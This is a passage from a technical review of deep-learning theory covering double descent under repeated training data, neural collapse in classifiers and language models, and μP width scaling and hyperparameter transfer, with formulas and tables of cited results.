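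The theorems assume that the features are independent and have equal variance. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a different data distribution in which error rises with more data even under the best ridge penalty. In practice nobody knows σ² or ‖β‖, so developers have to choose the penalty using a validation set. Nakkiran and colleagues also tuned weight penalties for convolutional networks, which again reduced or removed the peak. A developer who tunes weight decay properly may therefore never see double descent, even with a model at the threshold.

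### Why scaling studies show no bump

Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that double descent generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models, including those by Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams, or in Zhai and colleagues' 2022 study of vision transformers. Test loss falls without rising. They suggest that early stopping and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) may explain this. SGD can't be the whole reason, since some of Nakkiran and Kaplun's networks had clear peaks when trained with it.

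A simpler reason is that the models in these studies are far from the threshold. Belkin and colleagues had already estimated that fitting ImageNet exactly, with its million images and thousand classes, might take about a billion parameters. Many ImageNet networks had fewer, so they concluded that the classical U-shaped curve was the better guide for those networks. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA was trained on about 22 tokens per parameter, and most smaller open models are trained on many more per parameter.

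Single-pass training also keeps a model away from the threshold by limiting memorization. Effective model complexity is the number of examples the whole training procedure can fit, and a model that sees each token only once has little chance to memorize. The loss on each new batch stays close to the test loss, which is around 2 nats per token for an 800-million-parameter model, far above the zero loss that marks the threshold. Making the model larger lowers both losses together.

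### Repeating a tenth of the data brings the peak back

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at Anthropic found an exception in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022). They trained transformers of up to about a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiment, 90% of the tokens were unique text and 10% were copies of a small random subset. They kept these shares fixed and varied the size of the subset, so a smaller subset was repeated more times. They measured test loss on held-out text that excluded the repeated data.

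Repeating data a few times did little harm, as did repeating a tiny subset very many times, but intermediate numbers of repeats were very harmful. When an 800-million-parameter model saw 0.1% of the data about 100 times, its test loss rose nearly to that of a 340-million-parameter model. Hernandez and colleagues converted such losses into an effective model size, the size of a model trained on unique text that would reach the same loss.

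- With 1,220 repeats, models of 10 to 100 million parameters performed like models 0.55 times their size. At a billion parameters the multiplier had recovered to 0.8.
- With 122 repeats, the loss followed the normal scaling law up to about 100 million parameters and then departed from it. The damage was centred at around a billion parameters.

In each case the damage was worst around the point where the loss on the repeated text approached zero. When repeats made up 90% of the data, the test loss of some 800-million-parameter models also fell, rose and fell again during training, with the rise coming in the middle. At 50%, the rise became a long plateau. A smaller set of runs on Python code gave a similar but noisier pattern.

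The subset sizes help explain the location of the peak. Ten billion tokens of copies contain about 8 million distinct tokens at 1,220 repeats and about 82 million at 122 repeats. In both settings the damage occurs in models with roughly 1 to 12 parameters per distinct repeated token. A language model can therefore be far below the interpolation threshold for its whole training set but close to the threshold for one small part of it.

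It is less obvious why memorizing a tenth of the data should hurt predictions on everything else. Hernandez and colleagues offer some rough arithmetic. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, and a 400-million-parameter model about 2.2. Suppose the larger model spends half its capacity on memorizing the repeated tokens. Its average training loss becomes

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

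which is slightly lower than 2.0, so gradient descent has a reason to make the trade. If the subset is too big or has too few repeats, the model can't memorize it, and if it is tiny, memorizing it takes little capacity. The team presents this as a hypothesis. The damage was greatest to the model's ability to copy text from earlier in the prompt, which the section on induction heads takes up.

The harm could also persist after fine-tuning. A model pretrained on 90% repeated data at the worst repeat count and then fine-tuned on Python did worse than one trained on Python from scratch.

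Hernandez and colleagues didn't test weight decay, dropout or early stopping, which are the obvious remedies given the results on ridge regression. They measured loss, not performance on tasks. They repeated a random subset of the data, whereas developers usually repeat text they think is especially good.

### What this means for scarce data

The exception matters more than it did in 2022 because developers now repeat data more often. Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated their results to models with hundreds of billions of parameters and predicted significant damage from as few as two repeats. They cautioned that this prediction was for training runs of 100 billion tokens, and that larger models train for longer, which should reduce the harm.

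More recent measurements are less alarming, at least when the whole dataset repeats. In Chai and Xiong's study, repeated tokens were worth about half as much as fresh ones, on average, after four or five epochs. This needn't contradict the 2022 result, because the damage in Hernandez's experiments began at about one distinct token per parameter, and a model that sees 20 tokens per parameter over five epochs still has at least four distinct ones.

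Double descent could still affect a small, valuable subset repeated within a large run. In the first section's example, a full run repeats 10 billion tokens of mathematics ten times. A 70-billion-parameter model would have seven parameters per distinct mathematics token, which is inside the range where the smaller models did worse. Ten repeats may be too few for the model to memorize the text, and good regularization may prevent the problem anyway, so this is only a reason to check. Hernandez and colleagues suggest an easy check, which is to watch the training loss on the repeated subset. Damage is likely once that loss heads towards zero while the loss on other text does not.

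Fine-tuning usually puts the model at the other extreme, with many more parameters than tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 10 million tokens has 800 parameters per token, far above the damaged range. If effective complexity is what matters, though, a long enough run could still pass through a peak in test error while fitting the data, and stopping after a few epochs would avoid it. Hernandez and colleagues also cite evidence from Ouyang and colleagues (2022) that a model whose loss shows overfitting can still do well on the tasks people use it for.

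### Counting parameters and the case that nothing was mysterious

Another objection, which Jeffares and van der Schaar credit to Curth and colleagues (2023), is that the curve looks strange only because it plots error against the number of parameters, which may be a poor measure of complexity. For example, Belkin and colleagues enlarged their random forests by adding leaves to a tree up to the threshold, and by averaging more trees beyond it. Averaging smooths the predictions, so it is hard to see why both changes should be plotted as increases in the same quantity.

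In the linear calculation with 100 examples, the variance term is almost identical for 50 features and for 200, so by that measure the larger model is no more sensitive to noise. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) replaces the number of features with a measure of complexity for predictions on new inputs. When test error is plotted against this measure, the double-descent curve folds back into two similar U-shapes over a comparable range of complexity. The paper suggests treating ordinary least squares and smallest-norm least squares as two different procedures.

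*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) found something similar in neural networks. It estimated how many effective parameters networks of different sizes used on CIFAR-10. The number kept rising with network size on the training data, but on the test data it fell once the networks passed the threshold. On this view, bigger networks get better past the peak because they behave more simply on new inputs, which is close to what textbook theory would predict.

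Wilson argues that double descent was never mysterious or special to deep learning. Simple linear models show it, and long-standing theory can describe it. He explains the curve with effective dimensionality, which for a matrix with eigenvalues λᵢ is

Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α)

where α is a regularization constant. A large eigenvalue adds almost one to the sum and a small one adds almost nothing. Applied to the Hessian of the loss, the sum roughly counts the directions in parameter space that the data pins down. Wilson shows this number for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 and for a linear model. In both, it rises until the model can fit the data and then falls along with the test loss.

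Wilson argues that below the threshold, extra parameters mostly help the model fit the training data. Above it, all the candidate solutions fit equally well, so fit doesn't determine which one training finds. Flat solutions, which tolerate small changes in the weights, take up a growing share of the space as the model grows, so training is more likely to end in one. These solutions also tend to be simpler, meaning they compress into fewer bits. Wilson points to mathematical bounds on test error that improve with compressibility and don't get worse just because a model has many parameters. He uses the term "soft inductive bias" for allowing a very flexible model but preferring simple solutions among those that fit.

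This is persuasive for linear models, where the exact formulas give the peak and the second descent. It is less complete for neural networks. Flatness depends on how you write down the weights, as Dinh's paper on sharp minima showed, and Wilson accepts that flatter solutions don't always do better on new data. He also calls it an open question why larger networks tend to reach more compressible solutions, and the second descent in deep networks depends on that tendency.

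## Neural collapse: classifiers whose classes shrink to points (from 2020)

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied the internals of image classifiers that keep training after their training error reaches zero. They called this period the terminal phase of training. The network already labels every training image correctly, but the cross-entropy loss can still fall as the network becomes more confident.

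They measured the last-layer features, the vector h that the network computes for an input just before classifying it. The classifier gives each class c a score w_c · h + b_c, where w_c is a weight vector and b_c an offset, and picks the class with the highest score. During the terminal phase, four properties developed together, and they named the combination neural collapse.

1. Variability collapse: the features of all training examples in a class converge to one point, the class mean.
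2. Simplex geometry: measured from their common centre, the class means become equally long and equally far apart, at the widest possible angles.
3. Self-duality: each class's weight vector comes to point the same way as its class mean.
4. Nearest-centre decisions: the network ends up choosing the class whose mean is closest to h.

They also proved that the first two properties imply the other two if the classifier's weights are optimal for the features.

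The evidence came from 480 convolutional networks of three types (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet. Every class had the same number of training images, which meant cutting ImageNet to 600 per class. Training lasted 300 or 350 epochs, with no random changes to the images.

Papyan and colleagues linked collapse to better performance on new data. Test accuracy rose between the start and end of the terminal phase in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points over all 21. But two of the three exceptions were on ImageNet, the largest dataset, where accuracy fell from 65.41% to 64.45% for ResNet and from 65.04% to 62.38% for DenseNet. These networks were also far from the best available. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached about 76% on ImageNet in the pruning experiments.

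### The simplex

The angle between class means follows from a short calculation. Let v₁, …, v_C be the centred class means, rescaled to length one. They sum to zero because they have equal lengths and are measured from their own average. If every pair has the same cosine s, then

0 = |v₁ + … + v_C|² = C + C(C − 1)s, so s = −1/(C − 1)

A squared length can't be negative, so no arrangement with equal angles can have a lower cosine. Two classes point in opposite directions, three form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. The general name for these shapes is a simplex. With 10 classes the cosine is −0.11, an angle of about 96 degrees, and with 1,000 classes the angles are almost exactly right angles.

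The C vectors sum to zero, so you can work out any one of them from the others, and together they span at most C − 1 dimensions. A simplex needs all C − 1, so a layer of width d can fit a simplex of at most d + 1 classes.

### Why collapse minimizes the loss

The usual explanation leaves out almost the whole network. A large network can produce nearly any features for its training examples, so theorists treat the features as free variables and optimize them directly together with the classifier's weights. In its simplest form the problem is to minimize

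average cross-entropy + (λ/2)(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²)

where W holds the weight vectors, H holds one feature vector per training example, and λ is the strength of weight decay.

If the weight vectors are fixed, the best feature vector for an example depends only on its class. The penalty makes that vector unique, so all examples of a class end up at the same point. If the classes are equally large, the problem is symmetric across them, and arranging them as a simplex separates them with the smallest penalty. Each weight vector aligns with its class mean because that gives the highest score for a given length.

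In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) proved that simplexes are the only global minima of this problem, and that at every other point where the gradient is zero, the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. An optimizer that can escape those other points will therefore reach a simplex. They also found that fixing a ResNet18's last layer as a simplex and shrinking its features to one dimension per class cut memory by over 20% without hurting test performance.

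The inputs don't appear in this problem, so it can't explain what happens on new data. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found that the features of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 collapsed on the training images but not on the test images. In several of their settings, more collapse on the training data coincided with worse test performance.

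Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) proved in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* that the features of very deep networks can be treated as nearly free variables. Suppose a chain of L layers must multiply a number by eᵃ, and each layer multiplies it by 1 + x. When L is large, setting x = a/L is enough, and the total weight penalty is proportional to L × (a/L)² = a²/L, which approaches zero as L grows. Similarly, a deep residual network can move its features almost anywhere with almost no weight penalty, so its best solutions approach those of the free-feature problem.

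The theorem assumes balanced classes and only one correct label per input. It covers transformers whose MLP layers have a single weight matrix, while ordinary transformers have two per layer. With two matrices, the total penalty no longer vanishes, so the proof requires weight decay in the earlier layers to weaken as the network gets deeper. The experiments used networks of width 64 with 2 to 34 blocks, trained for 5,000 epochs on two image datasets and a set of film reviews. Collapse became stronger with depth.

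### Next-token prediction breaks every condition

A language model is also a classifier, with one class for each token in its vocabulary. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four conditions under which neural collapse normally appears, and language pretraining meets none of them.

There are too many classes. The smallest GPT-2 has a width of 768, which leaves room for a simplex of 769 classes, but it has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For C directions in d dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine between pairs is at least

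√((C − d)/(d(C − 1)))

which is about 0.036 here. In a perfect simplex of that many classes, the cosines would be only 0.00002 in size. The token directions have to overlap, as in the superposition that a later section covers.

Token frequencies are also very unequal. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, studied the free-feature problem with several large classes and several small ones. Once the ratio between the class sizes passes a threshold, the small classes' weight vectors all merge into one, and the classifier can no longer tell those classes apart. They called this minority collapse. They confirmed it with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, keeping 5,000 images in seven classes and fewer in the other three, and the merger happened near the predicted ratio. In a language model, the equivalent would be rare tokens becoming indistinguishable.

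The same context can be followed by different tokens, but the model computes the same features for it every time. Over half the sequences in Wu and Papyan's training data start with "Once upon a time", and about three quarters of those continue with a comma. If the features for the comma class and for another class that follows this context each shrank to a single point, the two points would be the same, so the classes could not be separate corners of a simplex.

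Finally, pretraining stops long before the terminal phase, while the loss is still far from zero. Ambiguous contexts would keep the loss above zero even with unlimited training.

### Linguistic Collapse

Wu and Papyan tested whether language models move towards collapse anyway. They trained 230 transformers on TinyStories, a set of children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote using about 1,500 different words. The models had 3.4 to 205 million parameters, widths of 64 to 1,024 and 1 to 12 layers, and trained for up to 10 epochs. Each of the 29,233 distinct tokens in the data is a class, so even the widest model had about 28 times as many classes as a simplex allows.

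They adapted the original measures to this setting. For each pair of tokens c and c′, they measured variability as

(σ_c² + σ_c′²) / (2‖μ_c − μ_c′‖⁴)

where μ_c is the mean feature vector of the contexts that token c follows, and σ_c² is the average squared distance of those vectors from it. They also measured whether the token means spread evenly over a sphere, a weaker requirement than a simplex that remains possible with many classes.

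To separate the effect of collapse from that of size, they then trained 21 copies of a two-layer model of width 768 on the same data in different orders. For each measure, the table gives the trend as models grew or trained longer, and the share of the variation in validation loss that the measure accounts for among the 21 copies (R²). The p-value is the chance of a correlation at least that strong if the measure and the loss were unrelated.

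| Measure | Trend with scale | R² among 21 copies | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variability within a token's class | Fell | 0.19 | 0.049 |
| Equal lengths of token means | Improved | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Equal angles between token means | Average overlap fell, but became less even | 0.22 | 0.032 |
| Even spread over a sphere | Improved | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Alignment of weight vectors with means | No consistent trend | 0.32 | 0.006 |
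| Evenness of that alignment across tokens | Improved | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Agreement with the nearest-centre rule | Mostly rose | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

In the full set of models, lower variability, a more even spread and more agreement with the nearest-centre rule were all associated with lower validation loss. Larger models are better at nearly everything, though, so the 21 copies are the more informative test. With seven measures, a cautious p-value threshold is 0.05/7, or about 0.007. Even spread, alignment and nearest-centre agreement pass it, but variability, the property that gave neural collapse its name, does not. Even for those that pass, a correlation doesn't show that collapse improves the model.

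The variability measure divides by the fourth power of the distance between means, so it also falls if all the features get longer. Wu and Papyan found that the token means get longer with width and with training, so part of the fall may come from this growth rather than from collapse.

The largest of these models is about 2,000 times smaller than the largest Llama 3 model and seven times smaller than the largest GPT-2. Wu and Papyan trained all 21 copies for a single epoch with weak weight decay and measured performance only by validation loss. They caution that the correlations may not hold in larger models.

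### A layer-by-layer law in larger models

He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, studied much larger models, including versions of Llama, Mistral 7B and two designs that are not transformers, Mamba and RWKV. At each layer, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the next token's number in the vocabulary from the features. The prediction residual is the share of the variance that the regression leaves unexplained. It fell by about the same factor ρ at every layer:

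residual at layer l ≈ ρ^(l−1) × residual at layer 1

The correlation between the layer number and the logarithm of the residual was −0.98 or stronger in all the main models. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the pattern appeared after about 8,000 of the 143,000 training steps. He and Su had earlier found a similar law in multilayer classifiers, where each layer improves class separation by about the same factor, so the regularity seems to have carried over.

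However, the regression is an odd test, because a token's number is just its position in a list, and two tokens with neighbouring numbers may have nothing in common. The total improvement can also be small. For GPT-1, ρ was about 0.993, which lowers the residual by only about 7% over its 12 layers. The law doesn't measure variability, angles or alignment, so it is not evidence that large models collapse. The law also failed for T5, which Google pretrained to fill in missing spans of text, even when He and Su tested the model on that task.

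### Semantic geometry before collapse

A perfect simplex would be strange for a language model, because it would put "cat" exactly as far from "dog" as from "tulip". Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, worked out what the free-feature account predicts when a context can have several next words. They build a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, enter 1 where the word follows the context in the data and 0 elsewhere, then subtract each column's average from its entries. In the limit of long training, the word and context vectors are approximately the factors of this table, so words that follow the same contexts get similar vectors.

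The largest factors, which capture the broadest distinctions, form first. In a small dataset of sentences about organisms, the first factor separated plants from animals, and the second separated mammals from other animals. The theory requires a width at least equal to the vocabulary size, but large language models are narrower than that.

Almost no long context occurs twice in the training data, so nearly all have only one observed next token. With balanced classes, the free-feature account again predicts a simplex that doesn't reflect meaning. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) tested this on three artificial languages in *Structure Before Collapse*. In the simplest, each of 800 inputs contained a colour word, a shape word and a unique number, and the model had to predict one of eight labels such as "red circle". The labels don't indicate that a red circle is more like a red square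 than a blue star.

The team trained transformers with up to 8 layers and a width of 64. They measured how similar the features were for every pair of inputs and compared the results with two idealized patterns, one based on shared colours and shapes and the other only on matching labels. By epoch 30, the largest model's features were grouped by colour and shape. By epoch 10,000, this structure had weakened and the features had moved towards the simplex. The shift was clearest in the larger models.

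If real language models follow the same order, they may keep their semantic structure because pretraining ends before collapse can erase it. The evidence comes only from tiny models trained on artificial data to predict one word per example rather than every word in a text.

### Where the four properties stand

In language pretraining, the exact simplex is impossible when the vocabulary exceeds the width by more than one, and variability can't disappear while identical contexts have different continuations. Wu and Papyan saw partial movement towards less variability, more evenly spread token means and nearest-centre decisions, but self-duality did not develop with scale in their models. None of the experiments above measured these properties in language models with a billion parameters or more, and the evidence for minority collapse comes from image classifiers, so both remain open questions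 for large models.

The original finding is more likely to carry over when a developer fine-tunes a language model as a classifier, for example to detect spam or judge whether a review is positive. Such tasks have only a few classes, each text usually has one correct label, and training may run for several epochs. Súkeník's team saw collapse strengthen with depth in transformers trained on film reviews, but those models were small and trained from scratch. Measuring the four properties in a fine-tuned model with billions of parameters would test this directly.

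## Width limits and hyperparameter transfer (from 2020)

How fast a network's features change during training depends mainly on the size of the initial weights and on the learning rate, and the best values of both change with the network's width. A developer can try hundreds of settings on a model with 40 million parameters, but at several billion parameters even a handful of full runs costs too much. Developers would therefore benefit from a rule that relates the best settings at one width to those at another. A usable one came out of theoretical work on the lazy limit, in which an infinitely wide network fits its data without learning features.

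### Which infinite-width limits learn features

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, studied a whole family of ways to scale a network as its width n grows. They called each one a parametrization, and described it with three kinds of exponent:

- a, for each layer: the network multiplies the layer's trainable weights by n^(−a) before using them.
- b, for each layer: the initial weights have standard deviation n^(−b).
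- c, for the whole network: the SGD learning rate is ηn^(−c).

Some of these choices make the learning rate too high for the width, so activations or outputs grow without limit as n increases. Others make it too low, so the network's function never changes. Yang and Hu proved that every other choice leads to a limit where either the last layer's features change by an amount that doesn't shrink with width or the network trains as a fixed kernel, but never both. After a fixed number of steps, the features have changed by about n^(−r), where r follows from the exponents, and the network learns features only if r = 0. The scaling in Jacot and colleagues' kernel theorem has r = 1/2.

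The two-layer network from the section on the lazy regime shows the difference. Its output was a sum over n neurons divided by √n. Divide by n instead, and raise the learning rate to ηn:

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ · x)

The derivative of f with respect to each weight is now of order 1/n, and a step moves each weight by about η at any width. Each neuron's contribution to the output changes by about η/n. These n changes have the same sign, so the output also moves by about η. Under the √n scaling, each weight moved by only about 1/√n. The initial output also shrinks to zero under the new scaling as the width grows, because the sum of n random terms grows only as √n. Yang and Hu proved that the initial output vanishes in every feature-learning limit in their family.

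Most software uses the standard parametrization, in which hidden and output weights start with variance 1/n, where n is the width, and the learning rate doesn't depend on n. In the infinite-width limit, the outputs blow up after a single step of SGD unless the learning rate falls as 1/n, in which case the limit is a kernel. This describes only the limit, not networks of ordinary width. Yang and Hu proved that exactly one parametrization, the maximal update parametrization (μP), lets every layer change as much as it can without a blow-up. In any other feature-learning limit, at least one layer behaves as if it were stuck at its initial values.

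Yang and Hu also computed the kernel and μP limits for Word2Vec, an early method of learning word vectors from text. In the kernel limit, the vectors for American cities and states were essentially random, while in the μP limit they formed separate groups. The μP limit also outperformed finite-width networks, which approached its performance as they got wider. Features don't change during training in a kernel limit, so pretraining there doesn't help with later tasks.

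### Counting what one Adam step does

This analysis covered SGD. The same pair and their colleagues extended the rules to Adam in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). You can derive the rule for hidden layers by counting.

A hidden unit adds up n inputs, each of order one, multiplied by n weights:

hᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ

The initial weights are random, with a typical size of 1/√n. Because the products have random signs, their sum hᵢ is about √n times the size of one product, which gives √n × 1/√n = 1 at any width.

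Now take one Adam step. Adam divides each gradient by its own typical size, so every weight changes by about η. The gradient for Wᵢⱼ is the gradient at unit i times the input xⱼ, so the direction of each change depends on the sign of xⱼ. If the next input resembles the previous one, the n changes are aligned with the n inputs and their effects add up instead of cancelling:

change in hᵢ ≈ ηn

For one training step to change a hidden unit by the same amount at every width n, the learning rate η must fall as 1/n. Suppose a learning rate of 0.001 works well at width 256, where one step changes a hidden unit by about 0.26. At width 8,192, the same learning rate would change it by about 8, several times its initial size. The wider network has 32 times as many inputs per unit, so its hidden layers need a learning rate of 0.001/32, or about 0.00003.

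Lowering the learning rate for the whole network would make the embeddings learn too slowly. The network looks up a token's embedding in a table without summing over n inputs, so a step changes each entry by η at any width. At a learning rate of 0.00003, the embeddings would learn 32 times more slowly than they did in the small model, so μP keeps the embedding learning rate constant.

The output layer sums over n inputs, so its learning rate falls as 1/n. Its initial weights must also be smaller than usual. Gradient descent moves the last hidden features in the direction of the output weights, so the n products of feature changes and weights add up instead of canceling. With weights of size 1/√n, their sum would be about √n. Weights of size 1/n keep it at order one. Attention needs a similar correction. A head scores a position with the dot product of two d-dimensional vectors, and transformers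 normally divide the score by √d, which suits unrelated vectors. Training makes the vectors related, so μP divides by d.

The table shows how each setting scales with width n.

| Layer | Initial variance, standard | Initial variance, μP | Adam learning rate, standard | Adam learning rate, μP | SGD learning rate, μP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input (embeddings) and biases | constant | constant | constant | constant | n |
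| Hidden | 1/n | 1/n | constant | 1/n | constant |
| Output | 1/n | 1/n² | constant | 1/n | 1/n |

The μP rules specify only how settings scale with width, and the constants come from tuning. An engineer can choose the constants so that μP and the standard parametrization are identical at one base width and differ at other widths.

The count also helps explain why GPT-3's developers, who used Adam, had to lower the learning rate as their models grew, while Google trained the T5 family, from 220 million to 11 billion parameters, with one set of hyperparameters. T5 used Adafactor, which rescales each update to match the overall size of the weight matrix. Its changes to individual hidden weights therefore shrink as 1/√n, which is part of the way to 1/n. *Tensor Programs V* offers this as a partial explanation.

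### Tuning 6.7 billion parameters with 40 million

If the rules keep training dynamics similar across widths, the best learning rate should be similar too. The paper's procedure, μTransfer, is to write the large model in μP, shrink it to make a proxy, search for good hyperparameters on the proxy and copy them to the large model.

In a small test on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate under the standard parametrization shifted by about a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192, but it stayed the same under μP. The team then trained a 40-million-parameter transformer to translate German into English. Trying five settings on this model took as much computation as trying 64 on a 4-million-parameter proxy. Over 25 repeats of the whole search, the median translation score was 35.33 with settings found on the proxy and 35.00 with settings found on the full model. Under the standard parametrization,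 copying settings from the proxy to the full model made training diverge.

The larger BERT experiment tested 256 combinations of settings on a proxy of about 13 million parameters, with 100,000 training steps each. The search used about as much computation as pretraining BERT-large (350 million parameters) once. With the copied settings, BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for the published settings of Megatron, a well-tuned implementation. Accuracy after fine-tuning rose from 86.3% to 87.0% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Settings from the same search also lowered the test loss of BERT-base (110 million parameters) from 1.995 to 1.970.

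The GPT-3 target had 6.7 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The proxy had a width of 256 and about 40 million parameters, making it 168 times smaller. Tuning the proxy took 7% of the computation needed to pretrain the target. The team compared the result with OpenAI's published scores and with a new run of the 6.7-billion-parameter model on its original settings.

| Measure | 6.7B, μP with proxy's settings | 6.7B, new run with original settings | 6.7B, published | 13B, published |
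| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Validation loss | 1.98 | 2.03 | – | – |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), no examples | 72.0% | 66.7% | 67.4% | 70.9% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word), no examples | 73.5% | 70.8% | 70.3% | 72.5% |
| LAMBADA, several examples | 74.7% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 81.3% |

Across the full set of tests, the μP model was comparable to the model with twice as many parameters. However, the team reported two flaws in this comparison. Their new run, meant to rule out differences in code, mistakenly used a different way of encoding positions in attention from the μP model. The μP model also kept diverging for numerical reasons until they trained it in 32-bit arithmetic, while the others used 16-bit. The experiment is good evidence that settings found using a 40-million-parameter proxy can work at 6.7 billion parameters, but much weaker evidence about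 how much of the improvement came from those settings.

Even in this account, settings such as dropout and weight decay don't transfer. Their best values depend on the size of the dataset as well as the model, and the rules don't cover the dataset.

### Released models and extensions

Developers have adopted the idea widely. *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) cites five reports on openly documented language models that used variants of μP, including ones from Cohere and the Falcon team. It adds that Meta tuned Llama 4 with an internal technique called MetaP, that configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest μP, and that the GPT-4 report cites *Tensor Programs V*. The evidence for the commercial models is indirect, because their developers haven't published the training details.

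A larger model usually has more layers as well as more width. If a transformer has twice as many layers and their changes are aligned, the residual stream changes twice as much. The usual correction multiplies each layer's output by a factor that falls with depth:

stream after layer = stream before layer + (depth ratio)^(−α) × layer output

where the depth ratio is the target's number of layers divided by the proxy's. With α = 1 the total change stays the same if the layers' changes are aligned. If they were unrelated, the total would grow only as the square root of depth, and α = 1/2 would be enough.

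Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, in which a small network called a router sends each token through only a few of many parallel MLPs. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) combined published μP rules for such models with the depth correction at α = 1, an adjustment to weight decay, and a rule for longer training. They tested the combination against a simpler method.

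### A test at pretraining scale

The simpler method kept the standard parametrization and one learning rate for all layers. Zhou and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters at up to seven learning rates each, on about 120 billion tokens. They extrapolated the losses to longer runs and fitted a formula for the best learning rate:

best learning rate ∝ N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

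where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For μTransfer they searched over learning rates and initial weight sizes on a 2-billion-parameter proxy trained on about 200 billion tokens.

Two target models were trained on 500 billion tokens. One had 4 billion parameters, with 530 million active for each token, and differed from the proxy only in width. The other had 12 billion, with 1.3 billion active. On MMLU and CMMLU, broad multiple-choice exams in English and Chinese, the models with the fitted learning rate scored higher than the μTransfer models, and the gap persisted through training.

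This is the largest direct comparison of the two approaches described here, and it is evidence against μTransfer as a complete recipe for pretraining. It is weaker evidence against the width rule, because both transfers also had to go from 200 to 500 billion tokens, and an error in the rule for training length or for mixtures of experts could have produced the same result. The fitted formula also required training models of four sizes.

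### Weight decay and the brief alignment

The count for hidden layers assumed that weight changes line up with the inputs. Kosson and colleagues measured this alignment while training LLaMA-style models on web text. They split the effect of an update into two factors:

relative change in a layer's output = alignment ratio × relative change in its weights

The alignment ratio measures how strongly the inputs align with the weight update relative to how strongly they align with the weights themselves. Under μP's assumptions, it grows as √n, where n is the width. μP compensates by using updates of size 1/n on weights of size 1/√n, so the relative change in the weights shrinks as 1/√n.

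The ratio depended on width early in training, but it quickly fell to about 1 at every measured width. From then on, narrow and wide models needed equal relative changes in their weights, so μP's smaller steps made the wide model's features change too slowly. Batch size is one reason for the fall. If SGD sees one example at a time, each update to a layer is a scaled copy of that layer's input, so the two align perfectly. An update from millions of tokens mixes many directions, so no single input aligns strongly with it.

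The best learning rates still transferred, and Kosson and colleagues credit weight decay. In the usual software, AdamW multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, where λ is the weight-decay setting. Decay lowers the average squared weight w² by about 2ηλw² per step, and Adam's updates raise it by about η². The two balance when

w² ≈ η/(2λ), so the relative change per step is η/w ≈ √(2ηλ)

At this point the relative change depends only on the product ηλ. When a developer makes the model m times as wide, μP divides η by m. If λ stays the same, the relative change falls by a factor of √m, as μP's theory requires. If the developer also multiplies λ by m, the product and the relative change stay the same at every width. This second option, called independent weight decay, contradicts the theory, but Kosson and colleagues got good transfer only with it in runs of 20 billion tokens with a billion-parameter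 model. They cite four earlier groups that found the same.

The weights take roughly 1/(ηλ) steps to reach this balance, or about 10,000 steps for a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1. Until then, μP gives wide models smaller relative weight updates, and afterwards weight decay cancels the difference. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mainly acts as an extra learning-rate warmup for wide models, and report that a stronger explicit warmup can largely replace it.

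Their experiments scaled the hidden layers' learning rate but left out μP's special rules for the output layer and attention, because Everett and colleagues (2024) had found these unnecessary for transfer. The argument also assumes that the relative size of each change is what matters. The original theory kept the absolute size constant, which is equivalent only at the start of training.

### The embedding learning rate

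Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, looked for the part of μP responsible for hyperparameter transfer. For a GPT-style transformer trained with AdamW, they listed four differences between μP and their version of the standard parametrization: the embedding learning rate, the initial size of the output weights, the learning rate of the normalization layers, and the scaling of attention scores. They trained models with all 16 combinations.

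Only the embedding learning rate made a large difference. Raising it in the standard parametrization removed training instabilities and made hyperparameters transfer nearly as well as in full μP. Lowering it in μP brought the instabilities back.

Their standard parametrization already scaled the learning rate as 1/n in every layer, including the hidden ones. The experiment therefore shows that once the learning rate is lowered to suit the hidden layers, most of the remaining benefit comes from exempting the embeddings from that reduction. It doesn't show that the hidden-layer rule is unnecessary. They also raised λ in proportion to n wherever the learning rate fell as 1/n, which amounts to independent weight decay, so their result is compatible with Kosson's.

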